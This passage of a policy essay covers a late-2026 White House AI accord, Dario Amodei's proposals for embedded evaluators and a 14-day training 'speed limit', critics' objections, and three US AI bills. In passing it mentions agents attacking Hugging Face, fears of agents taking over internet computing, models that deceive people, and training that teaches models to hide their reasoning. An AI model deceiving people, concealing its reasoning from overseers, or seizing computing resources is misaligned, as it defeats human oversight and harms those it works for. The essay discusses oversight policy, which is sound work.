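The three companies could still use an industry body to pay for tests that the government can't yet run. ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubted whether CAISI had the expertise and money to examine frontier models properly. A later law could adopt the tests that work, as states did with the engineers' boiler code. But state inspectors enforced that code, and nobody would yet enforce the AI tests.

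### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The accord calls for internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, but it has no legal force.

The accord initially lacked a timetable for some of its main steps. On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies to set one. Reuters reported the dates from a White House statement:

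| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce controls that monitor models' alignment and stop them from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
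| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

The control on access to computer systems addresses incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. But the published commitments do not specify a result that would require a company to stop training or withdraw a model, and no law punishes a company that misses a deadline. Meta could sign without giving up its objection to a common standards body, because each company runs its own controls.

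Each company also hires its own auditor, much as steamboat owners paid their own inspectors under the act of 1838. A company that dislikes the findings can presumably look for another firm, though an AI auditor could be stricter than the steamboat inspectors often were. The companies had only four weeks from the December meeting to hire auditors, while Illinois gave them a year after its law takes effect before the first compulsory audit. The first auditors will therefore likely start work before anyone has agreed on what they should check.

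### Embedded evaluators

Amodei had proposed a more demanding kind of outside check two weeks before the accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, he wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him a more capable group of agents could cause catastrophic harm. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

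He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would first admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. He allowed the steps to overlap.

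Embedded evaluators can see things that a test of a finished model would miss. If a company promises not to train its models in a way that teaches them to hide their reasoning, an evaluator who can read the training plans and talk to the engineers is much more likely to discover a breach than an auditor who receives only the final model. Amodei compared this arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

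Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals or a law. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. This partly supports Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good practice and others copy it to avoid losing staff or customers. However, the promise involved fairly little sacrifice compared with slowing down.

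Companies have found the promise harder to keep. Mowshowitz writes that they have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, to protect their intellectual property. That is an understandable reason for limits, but it leaves the company to decide which secrets its evaluator may see. Embedded evaluators at AI companies lack the legal powers that bank supervisors have to demand information.

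The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as arguing that laws take time, so companies should set standards together "in parallel with the regulatory route". He did not ask government to wait for these voluntary steps.

### A 14-day trial

His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came closer to a concrete proposal. Dated 30 November, it outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei also listed measures Anthropic had taken as first steps towards following the framework voluntarily.

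One measure was a trial of the speed limit, in which Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time, and that Amodei thought even a short wait would stop a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

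A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such waits might slow a company down. If a new model lets researchers work 1.2 times as fast as the previous one, they can do 14 days of their old work in about 11.7 days. A 14-day wait therefore delays the company by about 2.3 days.

| Research speed with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
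| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 4 times as fast | 10.5 days | 45 days | 67.5 days |

The rule is attractive because it slows companies most when a new model would speed up research most. It is also mild when each model is only somewhat better than the last. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That speedup presumably includes help from earlier models, so the gain from any single new model is probably smaller. In that case, Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed its progress by perhaps a few days per model. The AI Futures Project had suggested a wait of about nine months.

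A short wait can still be a useful trial. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, so Anthropic's managers have to decide which research counts as improving capabilities. An inspector would have to make the same decision under a 90-day rule, and a company can find the difficult cases as well in two weeks as in 90 days. But other companies and legislators will learn from the trial only if Anthropic publishes those cases or lets evaluators report on them.

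Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this had helped the company move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. He said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

### Objections to Amodei's plan

Outsiders can't easily check either measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The company also decides which work counts as safety and which counts as capabilities. The post notes that Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

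Anthropic had mentioned the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the post accepts that something was probably delayed. Securities law therefore made this voluntary measure a little more credible. No comparable document covers the 14-day wait.

Monitoring also achieves little if nobody has to act on the results. Mowshowitz supports audits and independent tests but doubts that they would have any "teeth". He thinks a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that revealed very little. He cites Anthropic, which keeps one document for California's SB 53 and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy. The experience at Peach Bottom suggests that he is right to worry, since the plant's problems continued despite private warnings from well-informed inspectors until a regulator closed it.

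Amodei replies that voluntary action cannot replace a law. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". This answers the objection in principle, but the essay's 14-day wait is in force without the penalties that would back up a legally required one.

The other common charge is regulatory capture. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Amodei wrote in his first essay that people had previously accused Anthropic of capture when it advocated regulation.

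The charge is less convincing because he argued in his plan that complying with the law should not protect companies from lawsuits, so Anthropic would take on new duties without gaining immunity. Ball's plan for private oversight would have given certified developers that protection. Large companies might still gain if the rules kept smaller rivals out, so a law would need to limit the most expensive duties to the few developers whose models could cause a catastrophe.

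### Preemption and the bills in Congress

The companies' plans also raised the question of federal preemption, since Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted to avoid a patchwork of rules. In 2025 some politicians had tried to block state AI regulation without passing federal rules to replace it, and Amodei had publicly opposed the effort.

In June, Anthropic proposed "surgical" preemption, which would override state laws only on the specific safety functions that a federal law covered. States could still regulate other matters, such as child safety. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agreed about frontier AI but would accept more preemption on ordinary questions such as labelling AI-generated content.

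Congress can override state AI laws with a single sentence, but developing the measurements and training the assessors needed for federal audits may take years, as the EU found with its standards. If preemption took effect first, companies could escape Illinois's audits before any federal audit replaced them. Congress could avoid this by letting state laws stand until the federal scheme is working. The case for preemption is also weaker than it looked in 2025, because the three states with frontier AI laws have made them broadly similar.

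By early December there were three serious federal proposals, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing and how much the government has to approve:

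- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to verify safety.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations but would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with supporters from both parties, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make models meet government standards.

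The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with pacing. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve, restrict what goes into developing them, or require a certain level of human oversight. The draft leaves the limit on speed to the agency, which could adjust it as evidence came in. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would be more specific and easier for a company to plan around, but harder to correct if Congress wrote the numbers into the statute.

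Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim considers this far too long given the pace of AI, though it would give CAISI time to develop standards and hire evaluators. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately. For more than a year, the secretary could therefore have clear legal power to do what Lutnick did in June, but no finished standards for deciding when to use it. An agreed scale for rating jailbreaks would be useful well before the rest of the law came into force.
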